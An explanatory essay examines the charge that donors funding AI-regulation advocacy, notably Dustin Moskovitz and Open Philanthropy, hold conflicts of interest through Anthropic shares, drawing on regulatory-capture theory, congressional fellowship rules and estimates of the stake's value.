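# Funders of AI regulation who own shares in AI companies: the conflict-of-interest charge

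## What the charge says, and how a rule could enrich an investor

Anthropic is an American company that sells AI models and does research on AI safety. Several of its early investors are also large donors to organisations that study the dangers of AI and press governments to regulate it. Critics see a conflict of interest. They argue that when a donor who owns part of an AI company funds groups that seek rules on AI, the rules help the company, and the donor makes money from what passes for charity. Some critics also accuse the company itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture through fear.

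Nobody disputes that some donors have held shares while giving to such groups. People disagree about whether the rules those groups want would raise the company's value, and about whether the donors gave even partly in the hope of gain.

### The donors who invested early

Anthropic (2021) announced on 28 May 2021 that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, a company's first large investment round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. The other investors the company named were James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

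Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the most important figure in the charge. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, supply most of the money behind Open Philanthropy, which has long been one of the largest funders of AI safety work and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tallinn also funds AI safety work and has called for a stop to AI training.

The next round, a Series B, raised a much larger sum, $580 million, according to EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good). Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and also donated to AI safety causes, led the round. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX put in roughly $500 million and received non-voting shares. After FTX collapsed, its bankruptcy estate sold the shares to repay creditors, so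 none of Bankman-Fried's philanthropies kept the gain.

### What a conflict of interest is

In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguishes between primary and secondary interests. The primary interest is the purpose a professional's work should serve, such as the welfare of patients. A secondary interest is anything else the professional stands to get from the work, such as money, promotion, recognition or favours for friends. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances are reasonably believed to create a substantial risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about the primary one.

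On this definition, a conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not it sways anybody. Thompson gives two reasons for leaving motives out of the definition. Investigating how much each motive weighed in a decision would be intolerably intrusive, and outsiders could seldom reach a confident answer, since even the person who decided may not know. An AI donor may therefore have a conflict even if money never influenced their decisions, and a critic who finds that the donor owns shares in AI companies has found only a risk of bias.

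Conflicts also vary in severity, which Thompson judges by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it could do. Undue influence is more likely when the financial interest is larger relative to the person's income or budget, when the tie is longer and closer, and when the person has more freedom to decide. The harm is greater when the consequences spread widely and nobody independent reviews the decision.

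Thompson had doctors and researchers in mind, and donors are an imperfect fit. A doctor owes a duty to the patient, while a donor owes the public nothing so definite. A company that lobbies for itself has no conflict, because everyone knows whose interest it serves. Donors are open to the charge because they say that their grants serve public safety. Legislators may listen to the groups they fund because those groups seem to have no commercial interest.

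### Why a company might want to be regulated

A company may profit from a rule even though obeying it costs money. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire their regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In his account, they chiefly want the state to protect them from newcomers. A cash subsidy attracts new firms, which then take a share of it, while a barrier to entry keeps the profits with existing firms. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938.

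Stigler also found industries using rules against competitors from outside. In the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to lorries, Texas and Louisiana set a load limit of 7,000 pounds for lorries that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, and 14,000 pounds for those that served only one. Stigler acknowledged that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, hurt the industry they cover, but he treated them as exceptions.

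Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a firm gains from a burden that it shares with its competitors. They modelled a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. Some measure raises everyone's costs; it might be an advertising race, a product standard or a government regulation. The small firms respond by producing less, and the price rises. If the dominant firm keeps its output where it was, it comes out ahead when

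price rise > increase in its own average cost.

Suppose a dominant firm sells 100 million units at $10 each. A new rule adds $1 to its cost per unit and $3 to the cost of each extra unit its small rivals make. The rivals cut production, and the price rises to $12. The firm takes in $2 more per unit and spends $1 more, a gain of $100 million. But if buyers readily do without the product, the price may rise by only 50 cents, and the same rule costs the firm $50 million.

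In this model, the dominant firm doesn't have to drive anyone out of business or sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war, so the strategy is cheap when it works. But it works only if it raises rivals' costs. Some AI laws apply only to developers that train very large models. If such a law exempts a company's smaller competitors, their costs don't rise, and the company has to pay for compliance without a rise in prices to cover it. The company can still gain at the expense of other large developers if they find the rule harder to meet.

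A rule can favour large firms and still be worth having. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts much of Stigler's argument but puts it less absolutely. Proving a new drug safe and effective is expensive, and established companies can afford it far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, imposed fixed costs that led many small banks to leave the business. Neither example shows whether the added safety was worth the lost competition. Even if someone showed that an AI rule would help Anthropic, that would not settle whether the rule was a good one.

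### Bootleggers and Baptists

The critics' favourite label comes from Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and noticed that industry representatives sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly rules. He explained this as the result of a coalition between groups that support the same rule for different reasons. For example, Baptists support laws that close bars on Sundays because they think drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support them because they sell liquor when the bars are shut.

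Sixteen years later, Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* added that bootleggers pay for the politics out of their expected profits, and that they care more about a rule's details than its principle. They want a ban on Sunday sales, for example, but a ban on Sunday drinking, which a Baptist might prefer, would ruin them. In one of Yandle's cases, protection of the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest in the Pacific Northwest to loggers. Lumber prices soared. The timber company Weyerhaeuser restricted logging on 320,000 acres to comply with the rules, but its profit for the first quarter of 1992 was 81% higher than a year before.

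Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied the idea to AI in June 2023. *Why AI Will Save the World* identifies the bootleggers as chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of approved AI vendors, protected from startups and open-source competitors. It also includes people who receive salaries or grants for warning about AI. It describes wealthy donors, including Bankman-Fried, as followers of a "cult" of AI risk, criticising their beliefs rather than their financial holdings. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen had repeated the Prohibition comparison on a podcast that a16z sponsors. According to The Decoder's summary, he concluded that big AI companies should be free to build but should not be "allowed to achieve regulatory capture".

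The charge had shifted to the funders by September 2025, when a16z's Collin McCune (2025) wrote in *The Precautionary Empire* that the financial backers of advocacy groups "often have a vested interest in slowing down competition". McCune did not name any backers or shareholdings. a16z also has an interest, since it invests in startups and runs a political programme on their behalf.

The donor-investor fits Yandle's theory awkwardly, because the theory assumes two distinct groups with different reasons for wanting the same law, and here one person may have both reasons. Observers can't separate the two reasons by listening to the donor's arguments, since a sincere donor and a cynical one would say the same things about safety. Yandle's remark about details is more useful. A donor whose groups press for provisions that spare Anthropic and burden its competitors looks more like a bootlegger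 than one whose groups ask for provisions that Anthropic would rather avoid. Andreessen himself granted that it "isn't sufficient to simply identify the actors and impugn their motives".

### What it takes to show capture

People often use "regulatory capture" for any rule that suits a large company. Stigler's article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out, does not contain the phrase. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it more narrowly. Capture occurs when the regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Someone who alleges it should therefore

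- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong,
- show that policy moved away from that baseline and toward the industry, and
- show that the industry meant this to happen and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Neither a motive nor a benefit meets this standard. Every regulation moves money around, so anyone looking for winners will nearly always find some. Carpenter and Moss give the example of an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created a federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to come to share the railways' view and to protect them from harsher legislation. Scholars have long quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it records only a prediction by one man with a stake in the outcome. Carpenter and Moss admit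 that they may miss real cases by setting such a high standard, but they think false diagnoses of capture are more common.

For AI, the hardest part is setting the public-interest baseline. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be read from statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency drifts from an existing law, but it helps much less when people disagree about what the first laws should contain. Much of the argument about capture in AI is an older disagreement about risk. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill millions of people will see a strict licensing rule as serving the public interest, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will see the same rule as a favor to incumbents.

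Another problem is that the definition concerns what the industry does, and a donor who owns shares is not the industry. Carpenter and Moss allow that other special interests, including activists, can capture regulation, but the accuser would still have to show that the donor deliberately steered policy for private benefit. They also describe "corrosive capture", in which firms get rules weakened or removed against the public interest. Companies and investors who campaign against AI rules can be accused of this on the same terms.

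### What a rule is worth to a shareholder

The financial side of the charge reduces to a short formula:

investor's gain = share of the company owned × change in the company's value

The change in the company's value equals the business it gains from rivals burdened by the rule, minus its own compliance costs and what it loses when the rule delays its products. A mild law may also benefit the company by preventing a stricter one, as Olney hoped for the railways.

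Take an imaginary company worth $1 trillion and an investor who owns 1% of it. Two possible rules might work out like this:

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Custom won from burdened rivals | +$9 billion | +$2 billion |
| Compliance costs | −$1 billion | −$1 billion |
| Delayed products | −$3 billion | −$6 billion |
| Change in company value | +$5 billion (+0.5%) | −$5 billion (−0.5%) |
| Change for the 1% investor | +$50 million | −$50 million |

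Both could be AI safety laws, and the same groups might support both. The size of the stake determines how much the investor could gain or lose, but whether the rule would bring a gain or a loss depends on the top three rows. Nobody can observe those directly, and people on each side estimate them to suit their case. An investor who also owns shares in a competitor has to estimate the rule's effect on that holding too, and it may cancel out the effect on the first.

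A possible $50 million gain may not justify the cost of a campaign. If the investor gives $20 million to advocacy groups and this raises the chance that Rule A passes by ten percentage points, the expected gain on the shares is $5 million, leaving an expected loss of $15 million. An investor with a 4% stake would break even. The company, with $5 billion at stake, could expect to gain $500 million from the same spending. Funding advocacy is therefore a far better way to make money for a company than for an investor with a small stake. Thompson's worry still stands, because someone with $10 billion in a single company may come to think well of its proposals without calculating the gain.

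Suppose the investor gives the shares to a charitable foundation before Rule A passes. The foundation then receives the $50 million gain, and the donor cannot spend it personally, which removes the crudest version of the charge. But a donor who directs the foundation still has $50 million more to give away, along with the influence and recognition that come with giving, and Thompson counts recognition among the secondary interests. The gift may also create new interests, because the foundation's staff and the groups that hope for its grants now have a stake in a budget that follows the share price. If the foundation spends the gain on AI policy groups, rather than on something unrelated such as malaria nets, a rule those groups campaigned for has helped to fund them.

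Promising to give the shares away changes less, since the donor still owns them and can reconsider. Divestment, meaning selling the stake and investing the money somewhere unrelated, changes the most, because the donor and the foundation no longer hold shares whose value a later rule could raise or lower. None of these arrangements changes how the rule affects the company or its competitors.

Four questions therefore decide how much there is to a particular accusation.

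1. **How large is the stake?** The percentage owned and its value both matter, and so does its weight in the donor's whole fortune or the foundation's whole budget.
2. **Who receives the gain?** It may be the donor, a foundation the donor controls, the groups that the foundation supports, or, as with FTX, creditors who had no part in the giving.
3. **Which way would the rule move the company's value?** The answer turns on the text of the rule and on who would bear its costs, and it can differ between two bills that the same group supports.
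4. **What did the donor and the groups disclose, and to whom?** Thompson's standard is whatever the people affected would want to know in order to judge how severe the conflict is. Here those people include the legislators who take the groups' advice. Thompson adds that disclosure is usually not enough by itself, since those who hear of a conflict may have no way to weigh it and nobody else to turn to.

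## Congressional fellows and White House staff with ties to Open Philanthropy's grantees

Open Philanthropy had close ties to an AI company before Anthropic existed. In March 2017 it recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a young non-profit laboratory and later the maker of ChatGPT. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board to oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's page announcing the grant, says its staff expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership, and less from OpenAI's use of the money.

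They also wrote that the grant was "not an investment" and that Open Philanthropy held no equity in OpenAI, so it would not profit if the laboratory became valuable. The personal ties were much closer than the financial one. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this at the foot of the page. Higher up, it said it had identified OpenAI and DeepMind as the most promising partners largely on its technical advisers' views, but it did not say whether those advisers included Dario Amodei and Christiano. By Thompson's definition, these personal ties created a conflict of interest even though nobody stood to profit from shares.

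The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues. Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. After running Open Philanthropy, he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, where he wrote about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, was president. Mathews and Goldman (2025), in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*, reported that the company had not announced the hire. Anthropic confirmed to them that he was working on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models.

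That job began more than a year after journalists first made the charge against Open Philanthropy's fellowships, so it cannot have influenced the grants those journalists wrote about. But the family tie to Anthropic's founders has existed since the company was founded.

### How the fellowships worked

In January 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for a program that placed people with technical training in AI and biosecurity policy jobs. It was then called the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship, and Open Philanthropy published the names and hosts of all fifteen fellows. Ten went to think tanks and other non-profits, three to executive agencies, and two to Congress, one in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich and the other with a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee.

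The people who ran the scheme then set up the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a separate non-profit, to continue it. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows take about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works, then talk to possible hosts. If a fellow and a host choose each other, Horizon funds a full-time placement of one or two years. Most fellows received a base salary of $105,000 and a health-insurance stipend, while recent graduates received $70,000. Zwetsloot had briefly been a contractor at OpenAI and helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that also depended mainly on Open Philanthropy.

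Horizon's other donors included the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation, but Moskovitz and Tuna were by far the largest donors for whom a figure is public. Their foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation.

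Outside groups were paying congressional staff long before this. The engineering association IEEE-USA has placed fellows in Congress since 1974, according to *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. Offices like the arrangement because they get expert help they could not otherwise afford.

### Politico's investigation and the replies

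On 13 October 2023 Politico published Brendan Bordelon's "How a Billionaire-Backed Network of AI Advisers Took Over Washington". *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its findings in Fortune. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was directing the chamber's work on AI with senators Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each of whom had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently announced a plan to license AI developers, also had such a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, both of which were involved in writing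 AI rules.

The critics in Politico's article made two complaints about policy. One was that the network directed Washington's attention to the long-term dangers of AI, and so away from rules on present-day harms that would restrict the companies sooner. The other was about licensing. The AI researcher Deborah Raji, whom The New American quotes from Politico's article, argued that only some companies would be able to cope with a licensing regime, which therefore "concentrates existing monopolies". The companies gain from the lack of a law in the first case and from a new law in the second. Both complaints could be true of different bills, but evidence for one doesn't support the other.

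Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the staffing itself "a conflict of interest," arguing that the AI industry was putting its own staff into Congress, where they might write the laws for their field.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that the foundation and Horizon were separate. He said Horizon's founders were consultants to Open Philanthropy when they started the fellowship, but only until they could set up a legal entity and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in screening, training or placing the fellows.

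Zwetsloot, speaking for Horizon, told the Chronicle that he had run the project independently from the start and that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off". Horizon takes no policy positions and doesn't teach any to its fellows, who agree with their hosts on what they will work on. Its fundraising policy requires it to refuse money from donors who seem to want particular policy outcomes. On fellows from big AI companies, Zwetsloot said that in his experience some former employees were quite critical of those companies. Horizon later told the Examiner that it does not screen applicants for ideology and that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum". By the Examiner's count, it had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Some fellows have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

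If these accounts are right, Open Philanthropy did not give fellows instructions, and no published reporting contradicts them on that. They are less convincing on whether Horizon depended on Open Philanthropy, which provided most of its budget. In a footnote to the OpenAI grant page, Open Philanthropy itself had warned that an organisation that gets a high proportion of its money from one funder may become "dependent on us and accountable primarily to us". Such dependence could influence Horizon even without instructions.

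### What the rules of Congress allow

Both chambers let outside organisations pay fellows, provided the programme is mainly for the fellow's education. The House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022) bars fellows from duties that would bring "any direct or indirect benefit" to the sponsor. In the manual's example, a scientist whose pharmaceutical company still pays her salary may work for the Science Committee, but not on legislation that would directly benefit the company.

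Under the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interest. On a narrow reading, the funder is Horizon, which sells nothing and has no stake in AI law. On a stricter reading, the funder is Moskovitz, who supplied most of Horizon's early money and owned shares in Anthropic, so Horizon fellows should not work on AI bills. The strict reading seems closer to the text, since the rule mentions individuals and depends on who primarily provides the funding. It would also bar most of the work senators wanted these fellows to do.

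Stretton's objection is better founded than its wording suggests, because a rule already in place arguably covered Horizon's fellows. They were not the AI industry's staff, although Blumenthal's fellow had been until shortly before.

Enforcement is weak for all congressional fellows. For POGO's *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*, Nicholas Trevino and Lydia Dennett examined 442 reports on Senate fellows from 2016 to 2018 and found that about 14% did not name the source of the fellow's income. The House required no such reports. Even a complete Senate report has to name only the organisation that pays the fellow, and nobody has to disclose who funds that organisation. A supervisor could truthfully write "Horizon" and leave out Moskovitz. The facts were public, since Anthropic had named him as an investor in 2021 and Open Philanthropy had published its grant, but a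 senator would have had to connect them.

POGO also places fellows in Congress, but under stricter rules. It publishes each fellow's stipend, requires fellows to agree not to work on anything that benefits POGO, and limits its contact with them to employment matters. Horizon could adopt similar rules for legislation that affects companies in which its donors own shares.

### White House staff and the Georgetown records

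Executive agencies borrow staff under a different authority, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets universities and non-profits lend employees to the government, often while still paying them. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the federal Office of Personnel Management, so outsiders find it hard to count them.

Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the charge in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He asked for a list of such staff and their agreements, and wrote that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of "his fellows" at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He also named Eric Schmidt, another of Anthropic's first investors, as a funder of White House science staff. From this he concluded that "large AI technology companies"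 were shaping policy from the inside to suppress competition. His footnotes cite press reports, including Politico's investigation and a New York Post article, so the letter adds no evidence for the charge. Cruz also treats a donor who owns shares in a company as if the donor were the company.

In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, based on records about Jason Matheny that it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Matheny, CSET's founding director, held senior posts in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. According to the records, he used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Benjamin Buchanan, a senior CSET staff member, and asked him to help develop the administration's AI policies. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government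 reimbursed the university monthly.

According to other reporting, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, which was nearly all of CSET's funding; Buchanan became one of the main architects of restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China; and Anthropic wrote to the new Trump administration in early 2025 in favour of keeping those restrictions. The Examiner connected these facts by writing that Buchanan "ultimately pushed for policies supported by Anthropic". It added that some people called the arrangement a conflict of interest, but the only such critic it named was Cruz.

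Buchanan replied that he had taken leave from his professorship, complied with every legal and ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress had passed the Act to bring technical academics into government, and that President Trump had also used it to hire AI experts. The newspaper also asked RAND, the research organisation that Matheny now runs, for comment but printed no reply.

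The Examiner itself cautioned that ties to CSET do not mean that the think tank or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The dates also count against the simplest version of the charge, that the funding began as a way to protect shares in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy began funding CSET two years before Anthropic raised its Series A, when those shares did not yet exist, and Matheny entered the White House about two months before the company announced that round. Anthropic's letter came years after Buchanan was hired, and shows that the company liked the policy once it was in place.

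### Following the charge link by link

The full accusation consists of four claims: the funder has a tie to an AI company, a group the funder supports pays the fellow, the fellow works on AI law, and the law helps the company.

Public records show that Open Philanthropy had ties to both OpenAI and Anthropic. It made a grant to OpenAI and held a board seat there, which gave it influence but no shares. Its ties to Anthropic were Moskovitz's personal investment and Karnofsky's marriage. In 2023 any gain on the Anthropic shares would have gone to Moskovitz himself, who did not move them to a charity until 2025.

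The second link is just as strong for the Horizon fellows but much weaker for Buchanan, because taxpayers covered the pay that Georgetown issued him. His remaining tie to Open Philanthropy is that he came from a think tank it had built up and might have wanted to return there.

Fellows worked on AI in offices that were writing AI bills, but it is seldom clear what any one of them contributed. The evidence is clearer in one case from POGO's investigation, in which a fellow paid $60,000 by the American Nuclear Society worked on an energy bill that the society had endorsed. The fellow wrote about the work on the society's blog, and Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked him by name. The closest cases at Horizon concern chips. Horizon's published profiles described one fellow as "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another as researching them at the Commerce Department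 bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks also had a Horizon fellow in his office around the time he introduced the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it.

The critics mostly assume the fourth link, and its plausibility depends on the policy. Licensing would keep out newcomers, as Raji argued and Stigler would have predicted, but it would also require Anthropic to get a regulator's approval for each new model. Nobody in this dispute has estimated which effect is larger. Chip controls fit the theory better because they raise costs for Chinese developers but not for American ones, though chipmakers such as Nvidia lose sales. The GAIN AI Act might also make chips easier for Anthropic to buy. But every American developer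 would share those advantages, including Anthropic's closest competitors, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has argued that a shortage of high-end chips is not what holds American firms back.

Even if critics established all four links, they would have to show that the prospect of gain explains the grants, and the sums involved make that doubtful. The Examiner put Moskovitz's stake at roughly $500 million in 2025. A rule that raised Anthropic's value by 0.5%, like Rule A in the earlier example, would have added $2.5 million to it. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone. To earn that back, Moskovitz would have needed a rule that raised the company's value by about 2.4% and that would not have passed without the fellows. A donor who expected the shares to multiply in value might calculate this differently. But Horizon lets its fellows choose their hosts and sends many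 of them to work on biosecurity, so funding it would be an odd way to seek a return on the shares.

A likelier explanation is that Open Philanthropy paid for expertise on the dangers of AI because its donors and staff had been worried about them since before Anthropic existed. This is still influence, because a rich donor who funds people already inclined to take a danger seriously can change what Congress pays attention to without telling anyone what to write. Those who think the danger is exaggerated have reason to object even if the donor owns no shares in AI companies.

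## Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's Anthropic shares

Part of the case against the fellowships was that Moskovitz, their largest known funder, owned shares in Anthropic. He and Cari Tuna moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 and no longer own shares in the company. The dispute since then has been over which nonprofit holds the stake and whether giving shares away ends a conflict of interest.

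### From the investment to the transfer

Anthropic did not say how much each investor put into its $124 million Series A in 2021, but Tallinn led the round, so Moskovitz probably contributed less than half. He "invested personally", according to a New York Times feature quoted in *Linkpost NY Times feature on Anthropic*.

He also served as a board observer, attending board meetings without a vote. Open Philanthropy had a closer tie through Luke Muehlhauser, a senior program officer who, according to the same feature, sat on Anthropic's board as a full member. Muehlhauser worked on Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, so for a time he both helped govern Anthropic and recommended money for groups that wanted to regulate companies like it. Unlike a small shareholder, a director has a legal duty to the company, so the seat mattered more than the shares by Thompson's test of how close a tie is.

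The fullest account of the transfer is a New York Times article of 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Matrice Jacobine (2026) reposted its opening in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple's spokesman, Mike Levine, told the newspaper they had put their stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling the stock on the public market. He declined to name the nonprofit.

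The transfer came more than a year after Politico's report on the fellowships, so it does not rebut the criticism made in 2023. But if Levine's account is accurate, Moskovitz will not keep the proceeds of the 2026 listing. No published evidence contradicts that account.

### Which nonprofit holds the shares

In September 2026 Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic who posts on X as kevinnbass (2026), announced that he had audited the company's finances and called for a congressional investigation. Bass wrote that Good Ventures Foundation held Moskovitz and Tuna's shares, which had grown in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and made up most of its portfolio. He argued that safety groups that depend on the foundation's grants therefore could not judge Anthropic independently.

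American private foundations file public tax returns, so readers can check part of this. Good Ventures' financial year ends in June, so a gift made in early 2025 would belong in the return for the year to June 2025. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* summarises the returns up to June 2024, when the foundation had net assets of $7.76 billion. That figure is close to Bass's but too early to include the shares.

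Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile for grant seekers, draws on a later return and puts the foundation's assets at $10.1 billion. Kindora labels the return fiscal year 2026, but it probably covers the year to June 2025, because the grants include money for a research programme's winter 2024–25 cohort. Assets had risen by about $2.2 billion, which could include a $500 million gift of shares, but other contributions and investment gains could also explain the whole rise. The foundation received $1.9 billion in contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million the year after.

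Neither summary lists the foundation's investments. The complete return should, because a private foundation has to attach a schedule of them, but an investment held through a partnership might appear only under the partnership's name.

Whether Bass is right that Anthropic makes up most of the portfolio depends on the date. If the foundation received the shares, they were about 5% of its assets in mid-2025. If they then rose to $7.7 billion while the foundation's other assets kept the same value, they would have made up about 45%. They could have passed half by the time of the listing.

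Good Ventures is the most obvious possible recipient of the shares, but there is at least one other. According to InfluenceWatch, a website critical of left-leaning donors, Tuna formed a separate nonprofit, Open Philanthropy Advisors, at the end of 2024. That was shortly before the transfer, but nothing published connects the new organisation to the shares.

The answer matters because American law sets different rules for different kinds of nonprofit. A private foundation must pay out roughly 5% of its investments each year. Tax law in effect bars it from lobbying, though it can give general support to groups that lobby. A "social welfare" organisation has no minimum payout, can lobby without limit and can spend some of its money on elections. If a social welfare organisation holds the shares, it could spend any gains from a rise in Anthropic's share price directly on campaigns on AI law.

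### How much the stake is worth

The Washington Examiner also reported the $500 million figure, and Bass's later figure looks like an extrapolation from it. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and $500 million was about 0.81% of that. In May 2026 a funding round valued the company at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). The same percentage would then have been worth $7.8 billion. The company made its stock market debut at $1.5 trillion, according to Pollard's Associated Press article *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026).

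| Date | Value of Anthropic | A constant 0.81% | Gain from a rule that adds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 million |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.8 billion | $39 million |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $12.2 billion | $61 million |

The later rows are too high, because a company that sells new shares shrinks the percentage that existing holders own:

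new percentage = old percentage × (1 − money raised ÷ valuation after the round)

The May 2026 round raised $65 billion, which diluted every existing holding by nearly 7% and would bring $7.8 billion down to $7.3 billion. Other rounds and the listing itself diluted the stake further. The Times said only that the stake would be worth billions. A fair guess is about $10 billion at the listing price, if the $500 million figure was right and the nonprofit has sold nothing.

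After this growth, it is no longer convincing to defend the donors by saying that the possible gain is too small to matter. With the stake at $10 billion, a rule would have to raise Anthropic's value by only about 0.12%, rather than 2.4%, for the stake's gain to match what Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023. A better defence is that the couple would not receive the gain.

They have other interests that AI rules could affect, and the same rule could help some and hurt others. Most of Moskovitz's wealth comes from a founding stake of about 2% in Meta, which also develops AI models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, a machine-written reference page. Bloomberg stopped counting the stake in May 2025, when filings no longer confirmed its size, and its estimate of his fortune fell by about $18 billion. If he still owns $18 billion of Meta stock, a rule that raised Anthropic's value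 by 0.5% and lowered Meta's by 0.3% would bring the nonprofit $50 million and cost Moskovitz $54 million.

Moskovitz is also chairman and majority owner of Asana, which sells project management software. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, he said that leading AI laboratories were among Asana's customers. He also accepted that AI could lead companies to buy Asana licences for fewer employees. Slower AI progress might therefore protect Asana but hurt Anthropic. A critic could allege self-interest based on his stake in any of the three companies, but would need to show why that stake influenced him and the others did not.

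### Moskovitz's own account

Moskovitz has long described his investments as a way to pay for his giving. In 2010 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to donate most of their fortunes. When he was buying large amounts of Asana stock in 2023, he described the purchases as the best way to invest in support of his philanthropy, according to a CNBC report that Newsio appears to have reposted. On this view, a profitable stake in Anthropic would always have gone to charity, and the transfer only made this happen sooner.

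In his statement to the Times, Moskovitz also said that he and Tuna had invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing." He said AI was now moving too fast, and that Anthropic and the other leading developers "should slow down and stop racing." He had already written on social media that he feared AI, including Anthropic's, was advancing too quickly for society to control.

Moskovitz's remark, made on the day Anthropic listed, seems at odds with the charge that he was seeking profit. He risked little by making it, since one former shareholder was unlikely to move the price of a company worth $1.5 trillion, and by then a fall in the price would not have cost him anything personally. The content of the remark matters more, because Yandle's bootleggers want rules that burden somebody else, and Moskovitz named Anthropic first among the companies that should slow down. A slowdown would delay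 Anthropic's products and the revenue investors expect from them. It might also leave the company's lead over smaller developers intact, so the request is not certain to lower its value, but someone trying to raise the share price would have easier things to ask for.

A separate complaint from people who worry about AI is that Moskovitz helped start one of the companies whose race he now deplores. This complaint is about his judgment in 2021 and would apply even if the investment had become worthless.

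### What the transfer changed

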